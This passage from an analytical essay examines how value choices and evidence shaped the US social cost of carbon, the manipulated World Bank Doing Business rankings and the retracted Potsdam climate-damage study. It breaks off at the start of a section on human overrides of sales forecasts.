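The report's five authors reject much of the criticism. McKitrick told Waldman they had gone through the internal reviewers' comments carefully and revised the draft. McKitrick (2026) points out in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* that the lawsuit led to the suspension of their work. The report was a draft open to public comment, and Curry says in E&E News' *Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work* that the five will answer the comments on their own. She blames the legal trouble on the department's paperwork.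 Curry also says that earlier assessments left out the subjects the group covered, so they were arguably selective too. Spencer calls it hypocritical to object to the government's use of the report, since governments use the UN panel's reports in the same way.

Spencer is right that usefulness to a government does not discredit a report. A group of dissenters can also be valuable, because specialists who agree may overlook their shared errors. John Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist and another author of the *Nature* comment, told Storrow that climate scientists are sensitive about publishing results that others might view negatively, though he thinks the scrutiny the field receives counteracts this. Wright could have appointed the five alongside scientists who disagreed with them and required both sides to answer each other in print.

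Wright's promise not to control the conclusions offers little protection, because he chose authors whose views were already well known. He could have kept the same promise to Hansen and four like-minded scientists, and their report would probably have put climate sensitivity near 4.5 K.

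## The US government's changing estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide

The endangerment finding established that greenhouse gases are harmful, but not how harmful. US agencies needed an estimate of the harm because presidents have long required them to weigh the costs of major rules against the benefits. For carbon dioxide they used the *social cost of carbon*, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of the gas. According to EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), agencies began to use it regularly after 2008, when a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the analysis behind it had left out this harm. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

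Since 2016, the official estimate of the harm from a metric ton of carbon dioxide has gone from about $50 to $7 or less, back up to $51, and then to $190. The government has had no estimate since 2025. Only the increase to $190 was based on much new evidence about the climate or the economy.

### How a model prices a tonne

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with models that combine a simple climate and a simple world economy. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus, a later Nobel laureate, first presented in 1990. Such a model projects population, income and emissions, in EPA's case as far as 2300. It converts the emissions into temperatures, partly on the basis of climate sensitivity. A damage function then converts the warming into money, for example through lost harvests, deaths from heat and flooded property. Analysts run the model twice, the second time with a little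 extra carbon dioxide in one year, and the difference between the runs is the damage from the extra gas. Finally they discount that damage, giving it less weight the later it comes:

social cost = sum over all years *t* of D(*t*) / (1 + r)^*t*

where D(*t*) is the extra damage per tonne *t* years from now and r is the annual discount rate.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the estimate of its harm depends heavily on the discount rate, r. At a rate of 2%, it is worth spending up to $13.80 today to prevent $100 of damage in 100 years. The limit falls to $5.20 at 3% and $0.12 at 7%.

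Economists often derive r from a rule named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first symbol, δ (delta), is the pure rate of time preference. It sets how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, simply because it comes later. If δ is zero, people alive in 2126 count as much as people alive now. The symbol g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter. The product ηg therefore gives future damage less weight on the grounds that richer descendants will miss the money less.

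Evidence can show that a forecast of g is wrong, but it can't show that a value of δ is wrong if δ is meant to express what one generation owes another. η is partly factual, because economists can estimate it from how people deal with risk, but it also expresses how much inequality between generations matters.

Small changes in these numbers have large effects on the estimate. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a statistical analysis of published estimates, found that raising δ by one percentage point lowered the estimate by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

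### Counting only American harm

The table shows the official figures for a tonne emitted in 2020. The last column applies them to a hypothetical rule that would cut emissions by 10 million tonnes and cost $400 million.

| Period | Cost per tonne | Discount rate | Harm counted | Benefit of the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $50 | 3% | Worldwide | $500 million |
| First Trump administration | $7 | 3% | United States only | $70 million |
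| First Trump administration | $1 | 7% | United States only | $10 million |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide | $510 million |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide | $1.9 billion |
| Since 2025 | None | – | – | Not counted |

The first three figures are in 2018 dollars and the others in 2020 dollars. The rule is worth its cost at $50 or more, but not at $7.

An interagency working group under President Obama had produced the 2016 figure by averaging three models, including DICE. Trump disbanded the group in March 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the estimates that followed in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). EPA had kept the same models, and its figure fell because it changed two assumptions, not because of new evidence about warming or damage. It counted only harm within the United States, which cut the figure from $50 to $7 at the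 same discount rate. It also added a discount rate of 7%, which cut the figure to $1.

Deciding whose harm to count is a value judgment, and counting only harm to Americans is defensible. Americans pay for American regulations, and Circular A-4, the government's general guidance on regulatory analysis, told agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents. Mannix, who had recommended the change to EPA, welcomed it in *Clean Power v. Clean Energy*. Montana's utility regulator argued that counting worldwide benefits makes little sense while other large emitters promise little in return.

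But every country can reason this way. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $5 of harm in each of ten countries, and each country could cut one tonne for $20. If each counted only the harm to itself, all ten would refuse, because each would pay $20 to save itself $5. If all ten made the cut, each would pay $20 and avoid $50 of harm. Montana's objection still has force, because a country that acts alone loses $15, so the argument for counting worldwide harm depends partly on whether other countries will also make cuts.

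The $7 figure was also weak as an estimate of harm to Americans. GAO reports that the three models were not designed to isolate harm to one country, and that EPA had to approximate the American share for one of them. EPA officials acknowledged that the models left out indirect effects. Instability and migration abroad can hurt Americans too, so $7 probably understated the harm to them. EPA did publish separate calculations using worldwide harm, so readers could see how much difference it made to count only harm to Americans.

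The 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital. The argument for using it is that money spent complying with a rule could have earned that return elsewhere. The 3% rate is what savers had earned on long-term government debt after inflation. Circular A-4 recommended calculating with both, and suggested also trying a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, who have no say in the decision.

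President Biden re-established the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases in January 2021 and gave it 30 days to produce an interim figure. The group's *Technical Support Document* (2021) set the figure at $51, which was the 2016 estimate adjusted for inflation. This reversed Trump's value choices, but neither his change nor Biden's added new evidence to the models.

Biden's instructions for the full update were somewhat one-sided. He told the group to look for ways in which existing methods took too little account of climate risk, environmental justice and fairness between generations. Correcting any of these shortcomings would probably raise the estimate. He did not order an equally thorough search for reasons the estimate might be too high, such as underestimating how well people will adapt.

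### The rise to $190

A better safeguard already existed in the National Academies' review of the working group's methods. The Obama working group had requested the review in 2015, and the committee reported in January 2017. It recommended splitting the calculation into four modules (population and emissions, climate, damage, and discounting) so that specialists could update each one separately. It wanted a simple climate model that agreed with current science, newer damage studies, and probabilities in place of a few fixed scenarios. It also recommended that discount rates follow the Ramsey rule, so that they vary with economic growth, and match observed interest rates in the near term. The committee suggested updating the estimate every five years.

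The expert committee finished judging the method before anyone knew what figure it would produce. But when GAO asked in 2020 who was responsible for acting on the committee's advice, the budget office said that no agency was.

In 2023, EPA did most of what the Academies had recommended. It averaged three damage functions and estimated the harm at $190 per tonne with a 2% discount rate, $120 with 2.5% and $340 with 1.5%. It thought these figures were probably too low, because they left out most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, among other things. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the work "a huge advance" and wrote that it met all of the Academies' short-term recommendations. Cropper had co-chaired the Academies' committee, so she was better placed to judge whether EPA had followed its advice than whether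 the advice was good.

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, had already made a very similar update, starting with DICE and changing one part at a time. Richard Newell, the committee's other co-chair, was a co-author. EPA used their model for one of its damage functions.

| Step | Cost per tonne | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
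| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | – |
| New climate model, projections and discounting method, at 3% | $59 | 11% |
| New damage functions | $80 | 15% |
| Discount rate lowered from 3% to 2% | $185 | 74% |

On this account, about a quarter of the rise came from new evidence and three quarters from the lower discount rate. But these shares depend on the order of the steps, because the changes multiply. The new evidence raised the estimate by a factor of 1.8, and the lower discount rate raised it by a factor of 2.3. If the researchers had lowered the discount rate first, and the factors had stayed the same, the estimate would have gone from $44 to $102 and then to $185, and the discount rate would have accounted for 41% of the rise.

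Rennert and colleagues chose 2% partly because interest rates had fallen substantially over several decades, so the lower rate was not purely a change of values either. The old 3% rested on the principle that the discount rate should match what savers earn, and anyone who accepts that principle has to lower the rate when savers earn less. That update only applies an existing rule, but adopting the rule is a value choice, since one could instead set the rate by reasoning directly about what the living owe their descendants. The rule must also apply when interest rates rise. They rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and if they stay high, an agency that follows the market should eventually raise its discount rate and accept a lower social cost of carbon.

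The new damage functions were better evidence, but they were still uncertain. Of the $185, deaths from changing temperatures contributed $90, agriculture $84 and rising seas only $2. The estimate for agriculture ran from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263. Damage studies can also be wrong, and a prominent estimate in *Nature* had to be withdrawn.

National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) mainly objected that EPA expected far lower total emissions than the government had before, yet reported about three times as much damage from each tonne. Lower emissions should reduce the harm per tonne, because an extra tonne does less damage in a cooler world. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which describes the 2023 version of DICE, gives a cost per tonne of $66 on the expected path of emissions and $50 on a lower, "optimal"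 path. But EPA's two results are compatible, because it had also changed the discount rate and the damage functions, and those changes raised the figure by more than lower emissions reduced it.

A complaint about procedure has more merit. EPRI (2021), a research institute that works largely for electricity companies, wrote that the government had released some earlier estimates in final rules without letting anyone comment on them, and that this had helped make the figure politically unstable. EPA did invite public comments on a draft of the 2023 report, but this did not keep the figure stable after the next election.

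### What discounting experts recommend

The National Academies explained how to choose a discount rate but did not name one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* notes that economists have reached no consensus. Moritz Drupp and colleagues measured the disagreement in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) by surveying more than 200 economists who had published on the subject. They asked for an overall rate and for a separate value for each part of the Ramsey rule.

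The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of about 2.3%. More than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, even if they preferred another rate. For δ, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. Most of the experts did not get their overall rate by putting their own numbers into the simple Ramsey rule, and those who agreed on 2% did so for different reasons.

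The survey is good evidence against a 7% discount rate, which is far from what most specialists would use for damage this distant. It is weaker evidence for any particular δ, because economists have no special authority on how much future people matter. Some of the same researchers later surveyed philosophers, who favoured similar climate policies for different reasons. The result therefore depends less on one profession, though academics in general may not share the public's values.

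Martin Hänsel and colleagues tested what the experts' values would mean for policy in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020). DICE can be used to price a tonne of carbon dioxide, but also to find the emissions path that gives the greatest total welfare, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. With Nordhaus's settings, including a δ of 1.5% and an η of 1.45, warming on that path reached about 3.5°C by 2100. If consumption grows by 2% a year, his values give a discount rate of 4.4%, so $100 of damage in a century is worth $1.35 today. The median expert's values, a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1, give a rate of 2.5% and a present value of $8.47.

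Hänsel and colleagues put each surveyed expert's ethical views into an updated DICE. About three quarters of these views led to an optimal path that kept warming within 2°C, and about a third led to one within 1.5°C. These results depend on the combination of the experts' ethics, the researchers' corrections to the model's treatment of carbon and heat, and a higher damage estimate. A politician would therefore mislead people by citing the study as proof that economists' values require a limit of 2°C, or by calling it purely scientific.

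### Deciding not to calculate

Trump ended the official estimate when he returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he signed an executive order, "Unleashing American Energy", that again disbanded the working group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The order called the calculation politicised, illogical and poorly grounded in science, and told EPA to consider eliminating it from federal decisions.

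In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark, 2025). If they have to estimate a rule's effect on emissions, they should not convert the tonnes into dollars. Clark expected exceptions to be "few to none". If an appeals court holds that a law requires a dollar value, agencies should ask the Justice Department about their options for not following that ruling elsewhere.

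Clark's reason was uncertainty. He listed eight sources of it, including future growth, population, technology and the discount rate, and argued that officials would rely too heavily on shaky climate figures when weighing them against more concrete costs. His warning is reasonable for the $190 estimate in particular, which looks more precise than it is when an agency prints it alone. Changing the discount rate by one percentage point can move the estimate from $120 to $340.

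Uncertainty is a poor reason for giving no estimate at all. Rennert and colleagues' 90% range was very wide, from $44 to $413, but it was entirely above zero, and so was the first Trump administration's estimate, even at a 7% discount rate. When an agency adds up costs and benefits in dollars and leaves out climate harm, the total is the same as if that harm were zero. Clark also listed as an open question whether, and how much, human emissions are changing the climate. He cited no study in support, and there is very strong evidence that they are changing it.

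By late 2026 the government had not replaced the estimate and was repealing rules that the $190 figure had helped to justify. In February, EPA repealed its vehicle standards and the endangerment finding. *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial* (Gross, 2026) reports that EPA revoked carbon limits for power plants in September, arguing that their emissions do not contribute to dangerous air pollution. GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* is the official record of that rule. *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026) reports that the administration announced in late October that it would rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. Those limits were apparently in the same rule with which EPA had published the $190 figure. According to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, it is unsettled whether the courts will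 accept a complete retreat from climate regulation.

EPA estimates that the repeal for vehicles will save Americans money. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from August 2026, puts the net cost at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. EPA and Resources for the Future used different models, so the missing carbon figure may explain only part of the gap. Resources for the Future also led the research behind the $185 estimate. In November, a second article in its series added about $780 billion in health damage from air pollution following the repeals for vehicles and power plants. That estimate does not depend on the social cost of carbon.

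### Values that replace evidence

Calculating a social cost of carbon requires value choices, so their presence alone does not show that a change to the estimate was improper. The philosopher Heather Douglas offers a finer test in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), which distinguishes two roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is itself the reason for accepting a claim, and an indirect role when it helps determine how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong.

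Suppose a regulator is unsure whether a chemical in paint causes cancer. If wrongly clearing it would kill people and wrongly banning it would only raise the price of paint, the regulator can reasonably ban it on moderate evidence. Values play the indirect role here, and Douglas thinks that scientists cannot and should not avoid it. But a regulator who concludes that the chemical is harmless because a ban would be expensive has used a value in place of evidence. Douglas rules that out when people judge what is true, though she allows values a direct role in other decisions, such as what to study.

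Her distinction helps sort the changes to the carbon estimate. Officials may appeal directly to values when they choose δ or decide whether to count harm to foreigners, provided they say so, because neither choice is a claim about how the world works. The size of crop losses, however, is a factual question. An official who lowers the estimate of those losses because energy should be cheap makes the same mistake as the regulator with the chemical, and so does one who raises it because the world needs stricter climate policy.

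A serious objection is that the indirect role can be abused to the same effect. The philosopher Kevin Elliott has argued that the boundary between the two roles is less clear than it looks. Someone who dislikes a conclusion never has to reject it because of their values, since they can say that a mistake would have serious consequences and keep asking for more evidence until no study could satisfy them. This is one-sided checking with a philosophical justification, and Douglas's distinction alone is not enough to detect it.

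Clark found climate damage too uncertain to express in dollars, partly because no one can predict growth and technology. But the savings from weaker vehicle standards also depend on forecasts, in this case of fuel and car prices, and EPA put a dollar figure on those savings. A higher standard of proof for climate damage would be fair if overestimating the damage were much worse than underestimating it. Clark's only argument for this was that the figures would mislead people, but an analysis without them can mislead people too.

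Changing a parameter is therefore a correction when evidence shows that the old value was wrong. Replacing the outdated damage functions was a correction, and so was replacing the 3% discount rate, if one accepts that the rate should follow the market. A change is a legitimate policy choice when the evidence leaves the question open, officials present the change as a choice, and they publish the results under the main alternatives. The government's decision to count only domestic harm from 2017 to 2020 nearly met these conditions, though its estimate of that harm was poor.

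Ending the estimate in 2025 is harder to defend. An administration could openly give no weight to foreigners or to people born after 2100, and voters could judge that choice. Trump and Clark instead said the estimate was factually flawed, without showing that the harm might be zero. Nobody has established that $190 is the right number, so dropping it is not in itself suppression. But the conclusion that a tonne of carbon dioxide does some harm worth counting is well supported, and officials were carrying out an order whose stated aim was to remove barriers to producing energy. That aim is a reason to suspect that they removed the conclusion because it was unwelcome.

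## Two economic results that were changed after completion

When Trump ended the official carbon estimate, anyone could read the order and judge its reasons. Managers at the World Bank changed a finished result in October 2017 without telling the public, which learned of it almost three years later. By contrast, after researchers in Potsdam published an estimate of climate damage in 2024, outsiders used the researchers' data to find faults in it. The researchers revised the estimate and later retracted it.

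### China's place in the 2018 ranking

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a local firm. Staff sent questionnaires to experts in each country about matters such as registering a company, borrowing and paying tax, and turned the answers into scores. The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), counted about 490,000 data points a year.

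The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the 2018 edition. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, report that the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital while Chinese officials were complaining about their country's rank of 78. China had carried out reforms, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more, so it was going to drop to 85 in the new edition.

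A manager approved that version for printing on 16 October 2017. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the managers responsible for the report. One manager told the investigators that the team had defended the data as accurate and wanted to publish them as calculated. The aides nevertheless asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's. Over the next two days, the managers considered several ways to raise China's rank.

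| Change considered | China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | Approved for printing on 16 October |
| Add Hong Kong's data | 70 | Chief executive Kristalina Georgieva ruled it out for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data too | Not calculated | The team had no data for Macao |
| Use only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Better than 85 | Other countries would have risen as well |
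| Alter three of China's data points | 78 | Published on 31 October |

The department's senior director then suggested publishing the real numbers with an explanation. Instead, according to the investigators, Georgieva asked her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the index's founders, to see the report through to publication. A few managers looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and where a change would do the "least damage" elsewhere.

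One was the score for a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and the team had at first given China only some of the available points for it, but now gave more. Because the law was unique to China, the change did not affect any other country's score. The team also altered figures for starting a business and paying taxes. Udayavani gives China's published overall score as 65.3, and ANI quotes the Bank's corrected figure of 64.5. This difference of 0.8 points out of 100 changed China's rank by seven places.

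The managers started from the rank they wanted and then looked for data they could defend changing. This was suppression, because nobody had found an error in the original result. Someone who saw only the decision about the loan law might still have accepted it, since the team could point to experts who supported the higher score.

China's officials could still have been right that the index measured their reforms badly. Kim had told them the method might need an update. The Bank could have announced a new method in advance and applied it to every country. China might then have risen or fallen. The managers rejected the one method change that would have treated other countries with two cities the same way, because it helped those countries too.

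### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

The 2020 edition also listed the countries that had improved most. A draft from August 2019 ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, according to Machen and colleagues. He sent an employee to Jordan to check whether its reforms were real, and the employee confirmed that the data were correct.

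The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for the country's treatment of debts and shortened the estimated time firms needed to comply with a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed that country's figure too. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the index measured. Djankov had also predicted in a speech there that the country's results would improve.

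Checking Jordan's reforms was reasonable in itself, because it was surprising that a country in economic trouble ranked first. Someone who hopes for a particular result can still check honestly if they accept a result they don't like. When the check didn't give Djankov's team the answer they wanted, they looked for another way to change the list.

The case of Azerbaijan is less clear. Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the experts whose questionnaire answers supplied the data. The team checked the reforms and confirmed most of them, but Djankov overruled it and left three out. He also brought forward a new method of scoring minority shareholder protection after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank's management later called the method technically sound and said the team had applied it consistently to all countries. The method may therefore have been an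 improvement, but Djankov timed its introduction with one country's result in mind. Bank staff told the investigators that new methods normally waited for the next edition, though none could produce a written rule.

The World Bank (2020) published its corrections in December 2020. Saudi Arabia was no longer the top improver, and Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten improvers (Taipei Times, 2020). The United Arab Emirates' score fell slightly, but its rank stayed at 16.

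### The denials and the end of the index

The three officials the investigators named gave different accounts. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his wish to be informed about China's rank for an order to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he gave such an order. Djankov denied any role in the 2018 edition and said he had been in London for most of the period. The investigators did not believe him, because emails and the Bank's access records placed him at its Washington offices.

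Georgieva, who had become managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the investigators reported, denied asking Djankov to get involved. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her part in the 2018 report. The IMF's executive board reviewed the allegations in October 2021, said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in office. The decision concerned her conduct and did not change China's rank, which the Bank's own review had already moved from 78 back to 85.

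The internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. The eight had kept quiet for years because they feared retaliation, before reporting the irregularities to new managers in June 2020. The Bank announced the problem that August and ended the index on 16 September 2021, when it released WilmerHale's findings. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that these events justified his earlier warning about how easily the rankings could be manipulated.

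Across three editions, the team made 112 changes after circulating its draft within the Bank. The auditors found that nine of them lacked an adequate written reason, and those nine were the irregularities that staff had reported. The auditors already knew which changes were suspect, which may have influenced their view of what counted as adequate. Even so, someone could have noticed the missing reasons much sooner, and a rule requiring a written reason for any change to a circulated figure would have narrowed the first check to nine changes. The ordinary review was less useful, since five of the irregular changes had passed all three of its stages.

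### How weather became a 19% loss of income

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* in April 2024. They used records from regions within 83 countries to study how changes in temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. Regional weather figures describe local conditions better than national averages do.

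The method, a regression, looks for the numbers that best link growth to weather across all the regions and years. In simplified form it is

growth = usual growth + b₀ × ΔT(this year) + b₁ × ΔT(last year) + … + b₁₀ × ΔT(ten years ago)

where ΔT is the change in temperature from the year before and each *b* is an effect that the method estimates. The full version had further terms for variable temperatures, total rainfall, wet days and extreme rain.

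Delayed effects add a great deal to the estimated loss. If a degree of warming lowers growth by 0.4 percentage points in the same year and by 0.2 points in each of the next five, output ends up about 1.4% lower. A study of the first year alone would find a loss of 0.4%. Kotz and colleagues applied their estimates to climate projections to calculate future losses.

They found that average income by mid-century would be 19% lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. Under high emissions, the loss by 2100 would be about 62%. These losses are relative to a hypothetical future, so people could still become richer. If incomes would otherwise have grown by 60%, a 19% loss would leave them about 30% above today's level.

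The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to assess climate risks. In November 2024, NGFS (2024) replaced its older damage estimates with ones based on Kotz and colleagues' study, and projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%. NGFS attributed most of the increase to the delayed effects. The same month, *Nature* added a note to the study warning of a problem with its data and methods.

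### Rerunning the study without Uzbekistan

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang at Stanford University found the problem by rerunning the analysis with a different country left out each time. Leaving out most countries made little difference. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% by 2050 and from 62% to 23% by 2100, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*.

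A result that depends on one country can still be correct. If only one country in a study had ever suffered a severe drought, removing it would change the estimated effect of drought, and keeping it would be right. The test identifies the influential data, and the researcher then has to find out whether they are accurate.

In the dataset, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. The World Bank's figures for the country's annual growth over 40 years range from -0.2% to 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 came from a different source than the later ones and had been converted with the wrong kind of exchange rate. The switch between sources therefore looked like an economic collapse.

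One country could have so much influence because a standard regression minimises the sum of its squared errors. An error of 90 percentage points is 30 times as large as an error of 3, but counts 900 times as much. If the weather in Uzbekistan happened to change around the time of the false collapse, the regression would treat part of the collapse as an effect of the weather and use that estimate for the rest of the world.

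### Regions that rise and fall together

Christof Schötz, a mathematician at the Technical University of Munich who also works at PIK, raised a separate problem. Kotz and colleagues used about 20 regions per country and treated them as largely independent when calculating uncertainty. But a recession or a new government affects a whole country. In *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, Schötz (2025) found that the growth the model did not explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step.

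For a simple average, the number of independent observations that *n* correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. With 20 regions and a ρ of 0.65 the answer is about 1.5. The exact loss of information in a regression also depends on how similar the regions' weather is, but the example shows why 20 regions can be worth far less than 20 countries.

When Schötz allowed for this, temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect. In the original study, the losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049, but in his version they were still not distinguishable by 2100. This means that researchers cannot distinguish a large effect from none by analysing these data in this way. It doesn't show that warming is harmless, and Schötz himself writes that climate change poses substantial risks to the world economy.

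### Revision and retraction

The authors accepted most of the criticism and posted a revised analysis in August 2025, with its data and code. They corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, allowed for more complicated long-term trends and included correlations between regions up to 500 km apart.

| Version | Loss by mid-century | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
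| Original, 2024 | 19% | 11–29% |
| Critics, without Uzbekistan | 6% | – |
| Authors' revision, 2025 | 17% | 6–31% |

PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives a new loss estimate of $32 trillion a year, about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times in the original study.

Hsiang objected to the change of method, telling the newspaper that scientists should not keep redesigning an experiment until it produces the result they hoped for. PIK replies that every change addressed a point the critics raised. Both sides already knew the result they were defending, but the critics had removed every country in turn, which left them less room to choose. The revision changed the data and the method together, and PIK's summary gives only the combined effect, a fall from 18.8% to 17.4%. Because the data and code are public, anyone could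 run the original method on the corrected data to see how much the new method contributed.

PIK also reports that the result stays within the main range of uncertainty when Uzbekistan is removed from the revised analysis. This is weak reassurance, because the range runs from 6% to 31% and even the critics' figure of 6% is at its lower edge.

Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision "still ignores many strong correlations". The authors replied in a statement from PIK (2025) that correlations weaken with distance, and that they had also tested a limit of 1,000 km and Schötz's preferred grouping by country. Schötz's figures suggest how both claims can be true. Regions more than 1,000 km apart in the same country had a correlation of 0.66, no lower than for close neighbours. Regions in different countries had a correlation of 0.17 when close and almost none when far apart. Distant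 regions are mostly in different countries, so the average over all pairs falls with distance even though distance matters little within a country. On these figures, a limit of 500 km leaves out correlations that matter in large countries such as China and the United States.

*Nature* decided that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility for the error, thanked the four critics by name and said they would submit a new version for peer review. They do not appear to have published one by late 2026.

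The central banks could have reacted sooner. After the critiques appeared, NGFS told users that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". NGFS was repeating the authors' own view of an analysis that nobody had yet reviewed, and it left out the critics' result of 6%. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account. It also promised a new method by the end of 2026 and an independent scientific committee to advise on future scenarios.

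### A correction that opponents welcomed

Opponents of climate policy were delighted. The conservative Washington Free Beacon mocked the study with the headline *Apocalypse Not*. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, called the retraction long overdue. Their reaction has no bearing on whether Uzbekistan's economy shrank by 90% in 2000. The World Bank's growth figures predated the dispute and came from outside the study, so anyone could use them to confirm the error, whatever their views on climate policy.

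The retraction does not support the further claim that climate damage is small. Without Uzbekistan's data, the study still projected a 23% loss by 2100 under high emissions. In *Major climate-GDP study under review after facing challenge* (Jacob, 2025), Frances Moore, an economist at the University of California, Davis, who worked on neither analysis, said such losses would be "extremely bad" and would greatly exceed the cost of cutting emissions.

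The same mistake might have gone unnoticed in a study with a more reassuring result, such as a loss of 6%. The 62% estimate attracted attention because of its size. Hsiang told Jacob that his team's "eyebrows went up" at the figure because most people consider even 20% very large. One of *Nature*'s reviewers had also found the results hard to believe, "purely subjectively", before approving the paper. If economists reran only the high estimates, the errors left in the published studies would mostly be in the low ones. The critics' figure agrees with earlier studies, but this is weak evidence for it because those studies may have had less scrutiny.

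But low estimates also attract criticism. *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change* (2023) argues that the usual methods understate losses because they rely on global average temperature. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner reported in November 2026 that ignoring differences between seasons leaves out further damage equal to about 16% of the usual estimate. NGFS also thought its older, lower damage estimates were likely to be too low, so it applied harsher assumptions to them. It switched to middle-of-the-range assumptions when it adopted Kotz and colleagues' higher estimates.

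These are mostly objections to methods, and they would not reveal a mistyped number. At least one reassuring study had such errors. Richard Tol's 2009 survey of damage estimates, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, dropped the minus signs from two earlier results, so its table showed two losses as gains. The journal published a correction in 2014, five years later. The Potsdam study was retracted less than 20 months after publication, but two cases are too few to establish a general bias. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of published studies and rerun each with one country removed at a time.

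### What readers could have checked

Kotz and colleagues had put their data and code online, so both groups of critics could check the study without anyone's permission. A reader in April 2024 could have compared the Uzbek figures with the World Bank's in an afternoon. Central banks employ many economists who could have run the country-by-country test before building scenarios on the study. For months, nobody with a stake in the result ran either check.

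A reader of *Doing Business 2018* had much less evidence to work with. The report showed China's rank and scores, but only the Bank had the draft that ranked China 85th, the record of changes and the experts' confidential answers. Recalculating the ranking from the published figures would have given 78 again, because the managers had altered those figures. Most of them also had no obvious second source, unlike the figure for Uzbekistan's growth. An outsider could have asked Chinese lawyers about the loan law, but the managers had chosen that law because lawyers disagreed about it.

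Machen and colleagues recommended giving outside researchers the underlying data after each edition and having independent auditors check it regularly. For a ranking like this one, the researchers would also need the version from before senior managers saw the results. Without it, they could check the Bank's arithmetic but not discover that China's rank had changed.

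## How often people are right when they overrule a model

The World Bank's managers published only their altered figure for China. But companies that forecast their sales often keep both the software's forecast and the one their staff preferred, and they soon learn what customers bought. Researchers can therefore count how often people improve on a model, and check whether they do better when they raise its forecast or when they lower it.

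### Sales forecasts in four companies

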